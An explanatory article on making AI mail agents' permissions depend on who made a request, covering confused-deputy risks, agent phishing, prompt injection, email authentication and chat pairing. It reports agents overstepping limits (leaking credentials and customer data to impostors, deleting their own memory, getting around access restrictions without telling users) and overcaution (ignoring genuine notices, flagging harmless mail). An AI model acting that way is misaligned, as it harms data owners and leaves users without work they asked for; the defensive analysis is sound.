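# Permissions for AI agents that depend on who made the request: verified identity and human approval for credentials and outbound email

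## What does it mean for an agent's permission to depend on who asked?

An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out steps by calling tools, which are operations such as searching a mailbox or sending an email. Companies connect agents to their inboxes to sort mail, fetch data from internal systems and answer colleagues, and the agents need permissions to do this work. The simplest kind of permission depends only on the agent, which either may or may not use a given tool. A permission can also depend on who made the request, how well their identity has been checked, which data the request concerns and where the result will go.

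Suppose an email signed "Dan" asks a company's mail agent for this week's customer export. The email says Dan is working from home and cannot get into the CRM, the company's database of customer contacts and contracts. (The example merges two emails that the security company Varonis sent to a test agent in *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026).) The agent has a fixed permission to read the CRM and send email. It may therefore send the file whether the real Dan wrote the message or a stranger typed the same words from a Gmail account opened in Dan's name, because a fixed permission depends only on the agent and the tool, not on the sender. Tightening the permission doesn't help much, since an agent without CRM access can't send the export to Dan either.

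The owner is the person or organisation that set up the agent and is allowed to change its permissions, here the company. The requester is the person or system whose message or event caused the agent to act. The trigger is the event that started the agent's current work, such as an email, a chat message or a scheduled job. In the example, the company is certain of the trigger because the email is in the mailbox, but it does not know whether the requester is Dan or someone else. The request context is the recorded facts about a request on which a permission can depend: requester, channel, strength of verification, data, destination and time.

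*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea by defining the context of an action as a tuple, C = (p, Tr, M, E, S, G), where p is the user's prompt, Tr the agent's actions and observations so far, M its memory, E the state of the systems around it, S the set of sources that have currently proved their identity, and G a graph of which source may reach which other. Two runs can produce the same action from the same text and differ only in C, and that difference determines whether the action is a violation. A filter that reads only the words of the request therefore can't distinguish Dan from the stranger, because the words are the same. One of the framework's checks is whether an action serves the user's objective, and Siu and colleagues concede that real systems can only approximate such judgements. The request context is simpler, because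 it is a list of facts that ordinary software can record before the model starts work.

An agent that takes requests from several people may give all of them the same permissions. OpenClaw is an agent platform that connects a model to local files and messaging services, and IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media authority, warns that its built-in security controls are limited. In documentation from May 2026, OpenClaw's developers wrote that everyone who can message an agent with tools can steer the same set of permissions. They said they had designed for a personal assistant with one trusted operator, and they advised mixed groups to run separate agents. A later overview, OpenClaw's *Security*, lists a topic called "Requester-scoped controls", so the May description may no longer hold in full.

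### What a skill can and cannot restrict

An owner who wants the agent to be careful with exports might first try a skill, a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that teaches an agent how to use tools for a kind of task. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a widely usable format in which a skill is a folder containing an instruction file named SKILL.md and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. The agent loads each skill's name and description at startup and reads the full instructions only when it activates the skill. A skill for customer exports could explain which report to run and how to format it, and include the line "confirm that the requester is an employee before sending anything".

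That line is advice to the model. The model can export customer data because its tools use the CRM credential and the mail account, which work whether or not it follows the advice. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. The program enforces the permission rules, while written instructions affect what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows. An owner who wants to enforce a restriction needs a policy check, which is code outside the model that returns allow, ask or deny before a tool call runs.

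The skill format has one field that resembles an access control, "allowed-tools", which lists tools the skill may use without asking the user for approval. The field cannot restrict what a requester may do. It is experimental, and support for it may vary between agents, according to the specification. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about agent security, pointed to this field when he called the specification "quite heavily under-specified".

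Skills can also misuse power that nobody meant them to have. According to Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem*, OpenClaw kept the keys to every connected service in a single plaintext file that every skill could read, so a skill for checking a calendar could read the key to a code repository. Auth0 sells a replacement for that file, as the article acknowledges, but the design it describes still shows that when all skills share the same credentials, one skill's text doesn't limit what the agent or another skill can do with them.

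### Who is asking, and what they may have

Authentication establishes who someone is, and authorization determines whether they may have what they ask for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats the two as separate because one can fail without the other. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request.

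Vivek Vuppala, who builds enterprise AI products, gives a hypothetical example in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. An employee named Emily asks her company's assistant for access to a customer dashboard. Her sign-in proves who she is and her request states what she wants, but neither determines what the assistant may do for her. The assistant can file a request for access. When Emily adds that the dashboard's owner is away and asks the assistant to grant the access directly, it tries, but the application blocks it even though her sign-in is still valid. Vuppala based the example on one of his team's test agents, which was told of a deadline and an absent owner and went straight to the permission system without anyone asking it to.

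Similarly, in the Dan example, the company might verify beyond doubt that Dan wrote the email, but he might have moved last month to a team that has no need for customer data. A system that only authenticates the sender would still send him the file.

Common software for building agents leaves this second question to whoever assembles the system. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, three packages that developers use to give models access to tools. All three control which tools the model can use, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails. The software can confirm that an account number has the right format without checking whether money may go to that account. In a demonstration with a mock merchant system,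 LangChain's standard path carried out a call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account. The paper is a single-author preprint that also proposes its own control to fill the gap, and developers can add checks or human approval themselves. The audit is therefore good evidence about defaults, but little evidence about how carefully companies configure what they deploy.

Least privilege is the older principle that a program or person should hold only the powers the job requires. OpenClaw's developers give a version of it in their advice to start with "the smallest access that still works". When an agent has many requesters, applying the principle to the agent alone can reduce access only so far. Suppose the sales team needs the CRM, the engineers need server logs and outside customers need only answers about opening hours. The smallest fixed set of permissions that serves everyone is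 the union of all three, and everyone who can write to the agent gets the union, including the customers. Making permission depend on the requester lets the owner apply least privilege to each request. This requires what security engineers call complete mediation, a check on every access at the moment of use, because a broad grant at startup is made before anyone has requested anything.

### The confused deputy

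Hardy (1988) named the failure in the Dan example in *The Confused Deputy*, which tells what he called a nearly true story from the computing company Tymshare. Engineers had installed a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics to its own file in SYSX, so the engineers had given it permission to write to files in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it valid and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

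Hardy finds a problem with each of the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to do that. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the list whenever a new one appeared. Hardy thought the trouble was that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to keep their authority separate. It wrote the statistics on the company's authority and should have written the debugging output on the user's. Tymshare's engineers added a system call that let the compiler choose whose authority to use for each file, but soon found that some programs needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have told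 the compiler to write the debugging output there.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the problem to four conditions. Take a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r), meaning a right r over an object o. A confused deputy occurs when:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U): the user lacks the privilege;
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D): the deputy has it;
3. U sends a request to D;
4. D exercises (o, r) as a consequence of that request.

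If U is the stranger, D the mail agent, o the customer export and r the right to send it out, then all four conditions hold once the agent replies. The conditions don't require malice or a malfunction, since Tymshare's compiler did exactly what it was programmed to do.

An agent is in some ways a worse deputy than the compiler, because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as one stretch of text. The compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging output, so an engineer could assign an authority to each. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an analysis of agents that work across organisations, adds that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever gives an instruction, and applies this to agents instructing other agents as well. If the model had to choose whose authority to use, a persuasive email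 could influence the choice, which is a good reason to have other software record the request context.

A verified employee can cause the same failure. Siu and colleagues describe an employee who has signed in properly and asks the agent for everyone's salaries. The agent has access to the personnel database, but the employee does not. Authentication succeeds, so only a check of the employee's own rights can stop the agent from answering.

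### Agent phishing and indirect prompt injection

Outsiders can turn a mail agent into a confused deputy in two main ways. In agent phishing, someone sends the agent a plausible request through a normal channel, and the agent acts on it even though the sender wasn't entitled to make it. The stranger's email is an example. In indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. For example, the real Dan, properly signed in, might ask the agent to summarise a supplier's brochure that contains an instruction to email the customer list to an outside address.

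The two attacks call for different defences. To defend against the phishing email, the company needs to check whether Dan sent the request. That check doesn't help against the brochure, because the requester really is Dan. The company instead has to track where content came from, since the instruction and the outside address came from the brochure, which has no authority to give the agent orders. OpenClaw's developers warn users that restricting access to the agent's owner does not keep out injected instructions, because they can arrive in whatever the agent reads.

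Varonis acknowledges a grey area, because an email asking for credentials also contains an instruction. Much depends on the job the owner gave the agent. If the agent only summarises mail, every email is material to summarise, and following an instruction in one is a successful prompt injection. If the agent answers colleagues' requests by email, an email can be a legitimate request, and the agent needs to establish whether a colleague sent it.

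Formal definitions have trouble with the same case. Siu and colleagues define an indirect prompt injection as requiring both an instruction from an unauthenticated source and an action that does not serve the user's task. The second condition sensibly exempts a recipe that tells a cooking agent to bake at 350°F. But if an agent's task is to answer requests, sending the stranger the export he requested could arguably serve that task, and so would not count as an injection. It would not count as a confused deputy either, because their narrower definition of that term covers only authenticated users. Their framework can still count the email as a violation, because it separately requires that data flow only to destinations with permission to receive it. The request context should therefore include the result's destination as well as the requester's name.

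*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains why both attacks work. It identifies three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Models cannot reliably rank instructions by their source, because they read everything as a single sequence of tokens. An attacker who can get text in front of an agent with all three capabilities can therefore ask it to fetch the data and send it. A mail agent has all three almost by definition, because the inbox is private, anyone with the address can write to it, and the agent can reply. Data can also leave in the request a tool makes to load an image from a web address.

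Willison advises people who assemble their own agents to avoid the combination entirely. That would make a mail agent much less useful, because it needs to read mail, look things up and reply. Contextual permissions are a compromise in which the agent keeps all three capabilities but cannot use them together for some requests. Varonis recommends a version of this, in which the data an agent can query is limited by the trust level of the trigger. A trust level is the class given to a request according to its channel and how well the requester was verified. The agent could not query the CRM in response to an email from an outside sender, but it might be able to for a message from a verified colleague.

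### Allow, ask or deny

For each tool call, the policy check compares the request context with the owner's rules and returns one of three answers. With Dan and the CRM, they might come out like this:

- Allow: Dan, signed in to the company chat, asks how many customers renewed this week, and the agent looks up the number and tells him there.
- Ask: Dan, signed in the same way, wants the full export sent to an outside consultant, and the email waits until the head of sales accepts or rejects it.
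- Deny: an unverified Gmail account signed "Dan" wants the export, and the policy check blocks the agent's call to the CRM.

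## What happens when an agent acts without checking who asked?

The emails signed "Dan" come from a test of how well written instructions protect an email agent. Varonis connected an OpenClaw agent named Pinchy to a Gmail inbox and filled the inbox with invented business material, including mock keys to Amazon's cloud service, exported customer data, conversations with colleagues and calendar invitations. Within Pinchy, an orchestrator agent read each incoming email, classified the task and planned a response, and a worker agent carried out the plan using a web browser, a command shell and Google's office services.

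Varonis ran every scenario under two sets of instructions. The Generic profile covered only productivity. The Strict profile added instructions to be careful about phishing and to verify a sender's identity before acting on a request. Varonis tested two models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and published the results in June 2026.

### Four phishing emails

In the first email, "Dan", the team lead, wrote from an outside Gmail account, claimed there was a production emergency and asked for access to the staging environment, a copy of the live system that engineers use for testing. Pinchy searched the mailbox, found the credentials and sent them back in plain text. They included cloud access keys, database connection strings and logins for internal machines. Pinchy did this under both profiles, even though the Strict one included an instruction to verify the sender. In its reasoning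 trace afterwards, the agent wrote that it had broken the rule.

The second email was the request for the week's customer export. Pinchy sent the file to the outside address, again under both profiles. It listed 247 business customers, with phone numbers, contract dates and about $1.28 million in monthly recurring revenue.

Pinchy did better with the other two emails. One offered a $100 gift card through a malicious link. Under the Generic profile, Pinchy opened the page and tried to redeem the card, but entered made-up credentials. When the site rejected them, it recognised the page as phishing and stopped. Under the Strict profile, it refused at once. The last email invited Pinchy to sign in to a timesheet service, which was a malicious app that Varonis had registered with Google. Under both profiles, Pinchy read the address the sign-in would send it to, visited that site, judged it suspicious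 and stopped before granting access. Varonis gave only partial credit for this, because even visiting a phishing site carries some risk.

Pinchy therefore inspected web pages well but often failed to question a colleague's identity. Varonis attributes the credential leak to urgency, saying the agent put the supposed emergency ahead of the check. Urgency can't be the whole explanation, because a casual request for the customer export worked just as well. Varonis also noticed that GPT-5.4 was more reluctant than Gemini 3.1 Pro to enter data on outside sites, but both were susceptible to the emails from "Dan".

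The post doesn't give the number of runs or any success rates, so a reader can't tell whether Pinchy sent the credentials every time or once in ten attempts. Varonis sells data security products and ends the post with an offer of a demonstration. It says the fixes that worked in its testing were "architectural rather than prompt-based", but it reports no results for the architectural ones, such as limiting data by channel or requiring approval for first-time recipients. The only fix with a reported effect is the email safety passage, which is part of the prompt. Varonis says it "measurably reduced" compromise but gives no figures.

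### Agents that obeyed people other than their owner

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let twenty AI researchers interact with six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and encouraged them to try to break the agents. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, persistent memory and access to the chat service Discord, with no restrictions on its tools. Four agents, including Ash and Jarvis, ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model. The other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

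The agents did most of what non-owners asked, provided it didn't look harmful. Doug and Mira listed directories, created files and transferred data for a researcher who had no authority over them. Another researcher accused Ash of a privacy breach, said time was running out and asked for a table of all recent emails. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents too, Ash sent him the text of nine unrelated emails. Doug treated a request to arrange a meeting with its owner as suspicious and refused, but disclosed the owner's private email address.

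Jarvis, an AI agent, managed a mailbox in which the researchers had planted a US Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details. It refused when a non-owner asked for the Social Security number, but when he asked for the full email, Jarvis sent it with nothing removed. The agent reacted to the wording of the request, although the same data would leave the mailbox either way. A rule attached to the email would have applied equally to both requests.

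In a third case, a researcher tested whether he could pass for Ash's owner by changing his Discord display name to the owner's, "Chris". In their existing channel, Ash noticed that his permanent user ID had not changed and refused. He then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier refusal and accepted him as Chris. It followed his instructions to delete the files that held its memory and configuration, change its name and give him administrative access. His user ID would have exposed him in the second channel too, but nothing required Ash to check it.

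Doug and Mira did refuse one impersonator. He emailed them claiming to be their owner, Andy, and said a thief had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents called this social engineering, then confirmed it by messaging the Discord account to ask whether Andy still controlled it. As Shapira and colleagues point out, the check was circular, because a thief in control of the account would also have said yes. The agents also rejected every other proof of identity the impersonator offered, so an owner who had really lost his accounts couldn't have regained their trust.

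These cases show that such failures can occur, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues say they did not try to estimate failure rates, and some details of the cases show that counting the failures would be misleading. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded. When a researcher asked both Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied, although both ran on the same model. The agents also resisted many attacks, including more than a dozen variations on messages with fake administrator tags.

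### Six thousand emails without a leak

The best-known counterexample is a public challenge described in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Fernando Irarrázaval, 2026). Irarrázaval invited anyone to email his OpenClaw agent, Fiu, and try to extract the contents of a file called secrets.env. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails in several languages, posing as administrators and auditors and inventing emergencies, but the secret never leaked. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and was protected by a few lines of instructions never to reveal credentials, change its own files, run commands or send data out because of an email.

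If the emails had been independent samples of one kind of attack, 6,000 attempts without a success would give 95% confidence that the true success rate was below about 1 in 2,000 (3 divided by 6,000). But the set-up made the attackers' job unusually hard. To save money, Irarrázaval told Fiu not to reply to emails, although it could. An attacker therefore had to persuade the agent to break two instructions at once, and couldn't use a failed attempt to improve the next one. Irarrázaval thinks an attack spread over 20 exchanged emails would be more dangerous than 20 single attempts.

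After about 500 emails, Fiu correctly noted in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. At first it processed emails in batches, and a few obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it more suspicious of the rest. Irarrázaval then changed the set-up so that Fiu processed each email in a fresh context.

The challenge contained no legitimate request for the secret, so an agent that ignored its mail would have had the same perfect score. Fiu's instruction was an absolute prohibition, which it could follow without knowing who had written to it. Pinchy had the harder job of helping the real Dan while refusing an impostor. The two agents also ran on different models, so we can't tell from these tests whether the model or the easier rule explains the different results.

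In *ClawSafety*, a test published in April 2026, agents rejected unknown email addresses whatever the message said, and flagged messages that openly asked for credentials even when the sender was trusted. Pinchy, by contrast, sent credentials to an unknown Gmail account that had asked for them. Requests for data in ClawSafety succeeded most often when they appeared to come from the team lead or a direct manager, and attacks that added something to a task already under way worked far better than new requests. If this holds generally, agents are most likely to comply with requests that appear to come from the people an attacker has most reason to impersonate.

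### Results on newer models

*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested fifteen models on emails in which a plausible colleague asks for a password or an access token. Each model read an email, chose an action such as reporting it or providing information, and drafted a reply if needed. Six of the models first read phishing emails from old public collections, and they detected every one and complied with none. The researchers then had another model revise the instructions for writing the emails, keeping a change only if the target model did worse. They excluded fake system commands, so the emails had to work by persuasion.

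Qwen3.7-Plus missed every revised phishing email written for it and complied with 83% of them, while Kimi K2.5 complied with 58%. GPT-5.4 missed more than half but complied with only 9%, and Claude Sonnet 5 caught all of those written for it.

Tan and colleagues tested the other nine models on a common batch of 20 emails, 11 of them phishing and 9 harmless. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with none of the malicious requests, while GPT-5-mini complied with seven and Qwen-Max with ten. But GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6 also each reported five of the nine harmless emails, and Opus 4.8 reported four. These batches are small, and in another one Opus 4.8 reported none of the eight harmless emails.

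Gemini 3.1 Pro passed AgentPhishing, but it was one of the two models with which Pinchy gave credentials to a stranger. In AgentPhishing, the model judged one email at a time and its choices had no effect, whereas Pinchy had a mailbox to search and a task to complete. A good score on isolated emails may not carry over to a working agent. Urgency may not be the main weakness. When Tan and colleagues rewrote their emails to stress authority and urgency, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash caught all of them, while emails that presented the request as the next step in existing work succeeded more often.

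An agent can also give a password to the wrong website. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with invented account details on genuine and fake login pages. In one setting, the user supplied a link and told the agent to log in. In the other, the user only asked it to sort an inbox, which contained either a phishing email or a genuine account notice. The table gives the percentage of phishing cases in which the agent leaked information and the percentage of genuine cases in which it submitted nothing.

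| Model | Told to log in: leaked | Told to log in: genuine task undone | Sorting inbox: leaked | Sorting inbox: genuine task undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9 | 13.7 | 1.8 | 63.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2 | 6.6 | 1.8 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6 | 0.1 | 9.4 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9 | 9.4 | 20.3 | 59.4 |

All seven models in the test leaked something in both settings. They leaked less when sorting the inbox, but mostly because they did less. Opus 4.8's leak rate in phishing cases fell from almost a third to 1.8%, but it also left 88.3% of the genuine notices without a response on the website. That measure is somewhat harsh, since nobody had asked the agent to log in, and an owner might be happy for it to leave account notices alone. Still, because the model rarely responded even to genuine notices, its low leak rate is poor evidence that it can tell a genuine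 site from a fake one.

### What written instructions change

Instructions can make agents much safer. 1Password, which sells a password manager, gave eight models routine office tasks containing traps, such as phishing links and passwords buried in meeting notes. Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials* (2026) reports safety scores from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Opus 4.6. Every model made at least one critical error in every run. 1Password then gave the models a short security skill. All eight improved, and several, including the three Claude models, made no critical errors in repeated runs. However, the measures Help Net Security describes are warnings, refusals and unsafe actions, so an agent could do well on them while refusing too much.

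In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, telling agents to be careful mainly made them do less. When the user's request for inbox sorting was worded cautiously, the five commercial models leaked in at most 3.1% of phishing cases, but they completed no more than 4.2% of the genuine ones.

Giving the agent facts to check worked better. In the setting where the user asked for a login, the researchers supplied each service's official web domain and told the agent to compare it with the link. Five of the seven models then leaked credentials less often and completed more genuine tasks. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and its completion rate rose by 23.4 percentage points. But the agents still made the basic mistake of checking the site's name and ignoring whether the connection was encrypted, so they accepted unencrypted pages with the right name even when told to verify the domain.

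Ordinary software would not have made that mistake. CredLeakBench defines an authorised destination as the official hostname over a valid encrypted connection. A policy check with the list of hostnames could apply that definition to every submission, and the wording of an email would not affect the result. Someone would have to keep the list up to date, but the agents that did well also needed someone to supply it.

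### Do better models make external rules unnecessary?

Other tests give more reason to rely on the model than the Varonis test does. Sonnet 5 resisted every email in AgentPhishing, including those written to exploit the other models, and Opus 4.6, with four prohibitions in its instructions, withstood thousands of attempts. A capable model can also notice a strange request from a genuine sender, which a fixed rule may miss. Irarrázaval became considerably less worried about prompt injection, but he writes that he still wouldn't trust an agent with arbitrary permissions.

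The main difficulty is that even a better model can't tell Dan from a stranger who writes the same words. The agent has to get evidence from somewhere else, as Doug and Mira tried to do when they asked the Discord account about itself. A better model might choose a better source, but someone outside the model has to provide one.

A small failure rate also matters more when attackers can keep trying. At Opus 4.8's 1.8% leak rate, the chance of at least one leak in 50 independent attempts would be 1 − 0.982⁵⁰, or about 60%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses one email will probably refuse a similar one. But attackers can also look for a variant that works. On average, Opus 4.8 leaked in 51.6% of cases with an unencrypted page and 4.7% with a certificate warning, so an attacker who knew this would use the unencrypted page.

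Agents can exceed their authority even when there is no attacker. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks and simulated harmless faults, such as a missing file or web page. In 64.9% of 2,000 runs, most of them with GPT-5, the agent responded with at least one act that the researchers classed as medium or high risk, such as getting around an access restriction. In half of those runs, it didn't tell the user. When a page on a researcher's website was missing, GPT-5 contacted third parties without authorisation in 65 of 120 runs under one agent program and in none under another. Language models graded the runs using categories that people had reviewed, and many of the agents had very broad access to their machines. The rate would probably be lower in a locked-down system, which is a reason to restrict agents' access. More "thinking effort" did not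 make these acts less frequent, and the researchers argue that more capable models are better at finding ways around obstacles.

An owner who relies on the model must also retest it whenever the model changes. If a company had moved its mail agent from GPT-5.6 to the smaller GPT-5-mini, compliance on the AgentPhishing batch would have risen from zero to seven of eleven cases. A rule outside the model that blocks emails containing credentials would keep working after the change.

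Better models are therefore a reason to have fewer rules for low-risk work, where a mistake does little harm and a refusal is annoying, but they are a weak reason to drop the rules on credentials and customer exports, which can't be recovered once sent. Those rules also depend on how the system identifies the requester. A system that trusted Discord display names would have accepted the person impersonating Chris in both channels, whereas Ash at least caught him in the first.

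## How can a system verify who made a request?

To verify a requester, a system needs evidence that an impostor couldn't type into the message. Mail servers, chat services and sign-in systems provide such evidence, and ordinary software can check it before the model reads the message. How much it proves depends on the channel. A signature at the bottom of an email and the sender's display name don't qualify.

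### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC check

An email has two sender addresses. People see the From address, while mail servers use the envelope address, known as MAIL FROM, to return mail they can't deliver. A sender can write almost anything in either. Three standards make forgery harder, but they deal only with the domain, the part of an address after the @.

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) covers the envelope address. *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email* (Kitterman, 2014) describes how a domain's owner can list the machines that may send mail under that domain and publish the list in the DNS, the internet's public directory of domain names. When a message arrives, the receiving server looks up the list for the envelope domain and checks whether the delivering machine is on it.

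With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs the message with a private key and includes a domain name in the signature. The receiving server fetches the matching public key from that domain's DNS records and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the message came through a server with access to the domain's private key.

Neither check involves the From address. A fraudster can register a domain, publish an SPF list for it, sign messages with its key, and still put someone else's address in the From field. DMARC was designed to close this gap, and Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, define the current version. The receiving server goes through five steps:

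1. It takes the domain from the From address. If there is no domain, or more than one, the check normally ends here.
2. It looks in the DNS for a DMARC record covering that domain. Without a record, DMARC doesn't apply.
3. It runs SPF and DKIM and notes which domains they validated.
4. It compares those domains with the From domain. In strict mode they must be identical. In relaxed mode, which nearly all domain owners find sufficient, they only have to belong to the same organisation, so a signature from one company subdomain can validate mail from another.
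5. It passes the message if at least one validated domain matches.

The domain's owner can also use the DMARC record to ask receivers to reject failed messages or treat them as suspicious, but each receiver decides what to do.

A pass proves that the domain's owner authorised the use of the domain in that message. Herr and Levine point out that it doesn't validate the part of the address before the @ or mean that the message is safe.

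### The stranger's Gmail account

Suppose the stranger opens a Gmail account in Dan's name and uses it to request the customer export. SPF passes because the message comes from one of Google's listed servers. DKIM passes because Google signs the message for gmail.com. The From address also ends in gmail.com, so the domains match and DMARC passes too. All three results are correct, but they show only that Gmail authorised a message from a Gmail account, not that Dan wrote it.

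DMARC would have helped if the stranger had forged Dan's work address. If the company publishes a DMARC record for its domain, say acme.example, a message from "dan@acme.example" sent through the stranger's own server would fail because neither SPF nor DKIM could validate a matching domain. But the stranger can pass DMARC by using Gmail, so an agent that trusts every email that passes would trust him.

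The company can catch the stranger by checking whether the full email address in the From field exactly matches the one in its staff directory. His Gmail address isn't in the directory, so his message fails this check. The software should ignore the display name, which the sender can choose freely. Herr and Levine describe false display names as an increasingly common form of abuse that is outside DMARC's scope.

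The directory match only works alongside DMARC, because anyone can type Dan's work address into the From field. If a message passes both checks, the company knows its own domain authorised a message with Dan's address. But the company still relies on its mail server to stop employees from sending mail under each other's names.

A policy check can read DMARC results from the Authentication-Results header, where receiving servers should record them, instead of running DMARC itself. It should accept only the header written by the company's own server, since a sender could include a fake one. It should also treat a missing result as a lack of proof. If a DNS lookup fails, for example, the message has neither passed nor failed.

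### Confirmation through a second channel

Sometimes the Gmail account really is Dan's. He may be locked out of his work account and have a good reason to ask for the file. The directory check can't distinguish him from the stranger, but the company can contact him through a second channel, such as his company chat account or the phone number in his staff record.

The contact details used to confirm a request must already be on file, because a reply to the email would reach whoever sent it, and a call to the number in its signature might too. The confirmation should also describe the request, including the data and the destination: "Did you ask us to send this week's customer export to this Gmail address?" If the company asks Dan only whether he emailed today, he might say yes while thinking of another message.

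The second channel must also be independent of the first. Doug and Mira overlooked this when they asked the Discord account about itself. A company can make a similar but less visible mistake if Dan's mailbox and chat account share a password, because a thief who has it can send the request from one and confirm it from the other.

The case for these two checks rests mainly on how email works, not on trials with agents. Varonis's test gives some indirect support, since an exact directory match, enforced outside the model, would have flagged both emails from "Dan".

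### What email checks miss and what they break

An attacker can register a domain that differs from the company's by one letter and publish valid SPF, DKIM and DMARC records for it. Messages from that domain will pass all three checks, because DMARC doesn't address lookalike domains. A person or model reading the address could easily miss the difference, but requiring an exact match with a directory entry catches it. This works even if the two addresses look identical on screen, because software compares the underlying characters.

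A colleague's compromised account is harder to detect. If an attacker signs in to Dan's real mailbox, the attacker's messages pass every email check and match the directory. Confirming the request through an independent channel can still expose the attacker, unless they control that channel too.

Someone who controls only a small part of a company's domain may also be able to send as Dan. In Herr and Levine's example, an attacker controls the DNS for evil.example.com and publishes an SPF list for it. If DMARC is in relaxed mode, he can then send a message as foo@example.com and pass the DMARC check. The domain's owner can prevent this by requiring strict matching. Overly broad SPF lists are a related problem because they authorise machines the company may not control. The DMARC working group considered dropping SPF from the standard but couldn't agree.

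Email checks can also fail for genuine messages. Suppose Dan writes to an address that forwards mail to another mailbox. The forwarding server isn't on his company's SPF list, so SPF will probably fail. If his company signs its mail with DKIM, the signature generally survives forwarding, so the message can still pass DMARC.

Mailing lists cause more trouble. They often add a footer or change the subject line, which can break the signature. To get their messages delivered, list operators now commonly replace the author's From address with the list's address or a rewritten version of the original. The message may then pass DMARC for the list's domain, but its From address no longer matches Dan's entry in the directory. Developers have worked on technical fixes for a decade, but according to Herr and Levine none is in wide use.

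A failed check therefore doesn't prove fraud. Under the standard, mail servers must not reject a message solely because the sender's domain policy calls for it, and must consider other evidence. An agent can leave an email that fails the check in the inbox for someone to read, but ask Dan to confirm the request through another channel before acting on it in his name.

### Pairing and allowlists in chat

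Chat services identify the account behind each message, usually by a permanent user ID that the agent's software can read directly. The software still needs to know which person the account belongs to.

OpenClaw's *Pairing* describes how the owner makes that connection. By default, when an unknown account sends the agent a direct message, the software replies with an eight-character code and doesn't process the message. The owner can then approve the request in a control panel after reviewing the sender's ID, or enter the code on the command line. The code expires after an hour, and each of the agent's channel accounts can have at most three pending requests.

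The strength of this proof depends on what the owner does before approving. The code identifies an account, but it doesn't show that the account is Dan's. If Dan reads the code aloud in the office, the owner has good reason to believe the account is his. But if the owner approves a request from "Dan" without checking, pairing permanently adds an account to the list based only on an unverified display name.

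OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* describes three other settings the owner can choose for direct messages. An allowlist blocks unlisted senders without offering them a code, an open policy admits everyone, and a disabled channel ignores direct messages. For groups, the owner can list the people who may trigger the agent or let any member do so. OpenClaw's developers consider it normal to let any member trigger the agent in a private room of trusted people, but recommend restrictions where strangers can join or post.

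In OpenClaw, pairing normally grants a sender only direct-message access to the agent. But if a new installation has no command owner yet, approving a sender from the command line automatically makes that sender the owner, who can change the agent's configuration and approve commands. In the control panel, an administrator has to select this option explicitly. An administrator who approves a stranger too quickly could therefore give them the owner's powers.

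By default, OpenClaw puts all direct messages into one shared session, which is convenient for a single owner with several devices. But if two approved people, such as Dan and a contractor, both write to the agent, the model sees their messages in one context and may mistake one person's request for the other's. The developers recommend a separate session for each sender in this situation, and separate installations for people who might attack one another. Either way, the policy check should take the requester's ID from the message that started the work, not from the model's account of the conversation.

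An allowlist controls who can trigger the agent, but it doesn't limit whose text the model reads. By default, an approved sender's message can bring in quoted replies and thread history from people who aren't on the list, but the owner can filter these out.

An allowlist also can't help when someone takes over an account on it. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) illustrates this with a test at the identity company Okta that assumed the owner's Telegram account was already compromised.

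### Signed-in sessions and passkeys

A company can get stronger proof of who made a request by making employees sign in to the application they use to talk to the agent. After an employee signs in, the server keeps a session that links later requests to that employee. In Biometric Update's example of Emily and the customer dashboard, the session identifies her to the assistant, and a trusted link connects her to the right account in the analytics application. Both steps use system identifiers, so the assistant doesn't have to guess which Emily is asking.

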